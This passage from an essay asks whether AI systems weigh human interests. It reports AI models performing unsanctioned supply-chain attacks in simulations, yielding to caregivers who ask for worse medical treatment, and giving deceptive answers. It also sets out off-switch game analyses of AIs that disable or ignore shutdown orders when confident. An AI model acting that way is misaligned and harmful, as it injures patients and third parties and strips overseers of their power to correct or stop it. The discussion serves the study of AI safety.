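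OpenAI's newer models attacked more, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the claim that the results were fabricated. It might have acted differently if it had thought they were genuine, although the attacks broke its instructions either way.

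This evidence shows that an AI can say what would harm people and still fail to protect them. But all of it comes from hacking exercises, and most of it from simulations, so it doesn't show how often these models would harm people while doing other work.

### Advice that affects a patient

In a hacking exercise, a model's task can conflict with a stranger's interests. A medical adviser's task is to serve the patient, so one might expect the patient's interests to have more influence.

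*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether four language models changed their advice when a patient said what mattered to her. The models, now about a year old, considered two cases based on real medical notes, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Each case came with one of 12 patient statements, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life, or with no statement. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was on a scale from 1 to 5.

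Every response from every model acknowledged the patient's values, but on average the ratings moved by only about half a point to just over one point, out of a possible four. Basu also describes this as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the study's own index implies 13% to 27%. Where the patient's values clearly favoured more or less aggressive treatment, the ratings moved in the right direction between 63% and 100% of the time. Telling one model to list the patient's values before it reasoned made its advice slightly less responsive to them.

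When the patient made no statement, the models' average ratings ranged from 2 to 3.5. A patient's treatment might therefore depend more on which model her clinic bought than on what she said she wanted.

The study is a small pilot in which each model was given each combination once and scored its own advice. A small change in advice isn't always a failure, since a patient's dislike of hospitals shouldn't change the advice very much if she might be having a heart attack. But a model's statement that it has considered a patient's values is not much evidence that it has.

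Many patients don't speak to the adviser. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a caregiver asked for advice about a child, an elderly parent or an animal. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines. A simulated caregiver asked neutral questions in some conversations and, in others with the same medical facts, wanted a treatment that the guidelines showed to be worse for the patient.

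Most models gave appropriate advice in about nine out of ten first replies to a neutral question. Among cases a model had handled well at first, the share that went wrong within five replies was 10 to 51 percentage points higher when the caregiver wanted the worse treatment than when the follow-up questions were neutral. Claude Sonnet 5 went wrong in 7% of cases at the first reply, 42% by the second and 70% by the fifth. In one case it offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug for a baby who was spitting up milk, while still giving medical objections to the drug. Like Mythos 5, it still had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it.

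A caregiver's manner mattered less than what the caregiver wanted. Expressing fear or claiming to know the patient best, without asking for the worse treatment, added only 2 to 7 points on average. But stressing practical difficulties was persuasive when the caregiver also wanted the worse treatment. GPT-5.6 Sol gave way in 34% of cases when the caregiver only wanted the worse treatment, and in 65% when the caregiver also stressed how hard the better one would be to manage.

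The researchers then used 112 cases about older people who could plausibly have asked for themselves. The wish for worse treatment had about the same overall effect whether it came from the patient or from her adult child. A good adviser would distinguish the two, since a competent woman may refuse a useful treatment for herself, but her son may not refuse it for her just to avoid the trouble. The models also often gave advice without asking what the patient wanted.

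Another AI model judged most of the replies and may have made mistakes, but two medical trainees who reviewed 60 conversations also found more bad advice when the caregiver wanted it. If the result holds, people's ability to object protects them from these models only when they are the ones talking. A baby is in much the same position as the cat, since both depend on what the user asks for.

### Letting people decide

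An AI that is unsure what someone wants could let her make the decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an AI would have a reason to do this. In the game, an AI is considering an action that will affect a person. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her switch it off if she objects.

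Suppose the AI thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20.

- If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it drops the idea, the value is 0.
- If it lets her decide and she knows which case it is, she allows the good action and vetoes the bad one. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The AI should therefore let her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that letting her decide is never worse than the alternatives if she always chooses what is best for herself, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be good or bad for her. The AI doesn't need a separate rule against disabling the switch, because her veto gives it useful information.

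But real people make mistakes, so the next table adds a person who makes the right choice 90% of the time. It uses the same payoffs and varies the AI's confidence that the action is good.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Act without asking | Drop the idea | Ask someone who is always right | Ask someone who is right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
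| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

When the AI is 60% or 90% confident, it does best by asking the fallible person. Above about 95%, it does better by acting on its own, because it expects her advice to do more harm than good. An AI that is completely certain gains nothing by asking, even if the person is always right.

The calculation uses the AI's confidence, which may have little to do with how often it is right. An AI that is 99% sure of a disastrous plan has the same reason to bypass the human as one that is 99% sure of a good plan. So the incentive to defer disappears when the AI is certain and wrong, which is when people most need a veto.

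Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programmer has made a sign error in the AI's description of human values. As a result, the AI calculates a value of +54 for an outcome worth −50 to the person, and it carries on when the person orders it to shut down. Learning more about what the person wants doesn't help, because the AI puts everything it learns into the same faulty formula.

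Programmers could hard-wire the AI to obey a shutdown order instead of letting it work out whether to obey. In Carey's example, this restores the case for using the AI, because the person can stop it whenever it turns out to be faulty. But a faulty AI has a reason to avoid the situations in which the order takes effect, if it can find a way to do so.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if a person is imperfectly rational, an AI will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI may not leave the switch alone even when the person is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation. For example, an AI might detect a gas leak that a homeowner can't smell, and have no time to explain. She would sensibly refuse to let it break a window, so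 it has a reason to break the window without asking.

An AI that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide, a possibility that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned and *The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasizes. This is a problem for a protector that relies on predictive knowledge, because the better it can predict a person's answer, the less it learns by asking her. The knowledge that helps it look after her therefore also weakens its reason to let her overrule it. An AI that valued empowerment would have another reason to leave the switch alone, since people who can't stop it have fewer options.

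Deference isn't always a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible to show a big red off-switch to a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. A far more capable AI might see adults the same way, and the adults would find it hard to tell whether the AI was right.

The game also assumes regard, since it starts with an AI that wants what is best for the person. It shows why such an AI might listen to her, but it can't explain how an AI would come to want that.

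### Building in care

Some researchers hope to give AI systems a motive that would last even when people could no longer control them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped create modern AI, proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI something like a maternal instinct. He told a conference in Las Vegas that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Fortune, 2025). He expects most superintelligent AI mothers to keep the instinct even if they could remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die.

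That last step is sensible, because someone who cares about her child has a reason to refuse a pill that would make her stop caring. But it explains only why care might last once it exists. Hinton has said that he doesn't know how engineers could create that care, and he was still promoting the idea in a radio interview in February 2026 (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

The comparison with mothers also leaves out much of what makes them care. Human mothers have hormones and an evolutionary history that favoured looking after their own children, and they were once children themselves. An AI would have none of this. Mothers also decide what their children eat and when they go to bed, which is reasonable partly because children grow up. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to Hinton's framing at the same conference and called instead for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Hinton contrasts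 mothers with assistants, whom people can fire, but being able to fire an AI would be an advantage for anyone who worries that it misunderstands them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has suggested building AI that cares about sentient life in general. According to *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, a summary by saanyaojha, Sutskever thinks this might be easier than making an AI care only about humans. A sentient AI might model other beings with the same circuitry it used to model itself, much as some scientists think mirror neurons work in the brain. He presented this only as a candidate solution.

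The idea resembles Lipps's view of empathy as resonance, and it has similar problems. A con artist may use his own feelings to work out what will frighten a victim, and shared circuitry could likewise help an AI predict people without making it care about them. It could also make the AI assume that people are like itself, a mistake the keeper made about her solitary octopus. If AI systems can be sentient, there may eventually be far more of them than humans. An AI that cared about all sentient life might then give humans a small share of its attention.

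In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tested a related method on language models. They trained each model to process sentences about itself and sentences about someone else with more similar internal activity. They hoped that a model that represents others much as it represents itself would be less likely to deceive them. In the main test, a would-be burglar asks which room to go to, and the model counts as deceptive if it recommends the room with the cheap item. Deceptive answers fell from 74% to 17% in a small model and from 100% to 3% in the largest one.

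These are big changes, and the training had little effect on the models' other abilities. But the test measured honesty towards a burglar. A person who cared about the homeowner might well lie to the burglar, so a more honest answer isn't evidence of more care. Blurring the difference between self and other could also make a model worse at noticing when someone wants something it wouldn't. A better test would measure whether the training changes what a model does when helping a person would interfere with its task, as in AISI's exercises.

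### Would humans count?

Even if an AI could have regard for other beings, it would need a reason to include humans. The grounds people use for including animals don't all work equally well for an AI that is more capable than humans.

Sentience is the most promising basis for an AI's regard for humans. Humans can suffer, and an AI that accepted Singer's principle of equal consideration couldn't discount a person's pain because she was bad at mathematics. But it could add up interests, and if there were trillions of sentient machines, their combined interests might outweigh those of humans, as the worms' interests outweighed the hens'.

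Respect for autonomy would protect people differently. If Mogensen is right that it is wrong to obstruct someone who directs her own life, the AI would have to let people make their own decisions, even ones it thought were poor. Korsgaard's argument may have less force. She starts with an agent that treats its own good as important and asks that agent to be consistent, so an AI with no good of its own could reject the first step.

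Even an AI that gives humans moral standing might think they have less of it than other beings. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Kagan argues that beings with greater mental capacities have higher moral standing, so the same suffering counts for more in an elephant than in a mouse. He accepts that a being whose capacities exceeded a human's by as much as a human's exceed a dog's would presumably count for more than any human. If an AI had ten times a human's standing, avoiding a harm to the AI could justify causing the same harm to nine people.

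In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that personhood is a threshold. Anyone who can give and respond to reasons, and so hold others accountable and answer to them, is above it, and being better at this doesn't raise their moral status. Voting is similar, since a professor of politics gets one vote like everyone else. If Buchanan is right, a more capable agent would owe an ordinary adult the same basic respect it owed its equals.

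A critic can ask why there should be only one threshold. Humans think they are above an important threshold and dogs are below it, and a much more capable being might find another one that humans fall below. Buchanan replies that nobody has explained what a standing higher than a person's would be. The philosopher Nicholas Agar points out that this is weak evidence, because a sheep couldn't explain what is special about persons either.

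Buchanan's view also gives weaker protection to humans who can't exchange reasons, such as newborns and people with severe dementia. Kagan's view at least gives them some standing for the capacities they have, though it could rank them below healthy adults. A standard based on sentience protects them more securely than either view, as long as the AI doesn't assume, as surgeons once did, that newborns can't feel pain.

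Buchanan's view is better than Kagan's for most people who might live under a superior agent, but that doesn't make it true. People have an obvious interest in believing that no being has higher moral standing than they do. They also tend to find Kagan's ranking more convincing when they compare themselves with pigs than with a superior agent.

### Who chooses whose interests count

Developers might hope to avoid these questions by having an AI learn its values from people. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that they can't. Moret follows Seth Baum, who distinguishes three matters that designers have to settle before an AI can learn anyone's values:

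- *Standing*: whose views or interests the AI includes.
- *Measurement*: how it finds out what those views or interests are.
- *Aggregation*: how it combines them when they conflict.

An AI can't learn whose wishes to count by asking people, since it has to know which people to ask. Moret's main example is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. Under this proposal, an AI would work out what humans would agree to want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act on that. The AI wouldn't be given a fixed list of values, but it would be designed to extrapolate only the wishes of humans who are alive now.

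Defenders of the proposal reply that leaving out animals may not matter, because the AI would protect them if humans would care about them after enough reflection. Moret answers by imagining an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose company built it. The executive might also become generous after enough reflection, but hardly anyone would want to depend on that. Moret thinks animals have even more reason to worry, because people have treated them so badly.

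Moret would therefore have the AI directly consider the interests of all sentient beings, including any sentient machines. This removes a risk for animals but creates another for humans, who would be a small minority. Moret concedes that the practical reasons against including everyone could outweigh the case for it.

The argument also applies when humans are the weaker party. If designers leave the question of moral standing open, an AI that came to agree with Kagan might decide that humans count for little, and one that agreed with Buchanan would have to decide which humans are above the threshold. Writing humans into the AI's goals would avoid that, but the instruction might not determine what the AI does. Mythos 5 could say that the maintainer was a real person it shouldn't harm, but it attacked him anyway.
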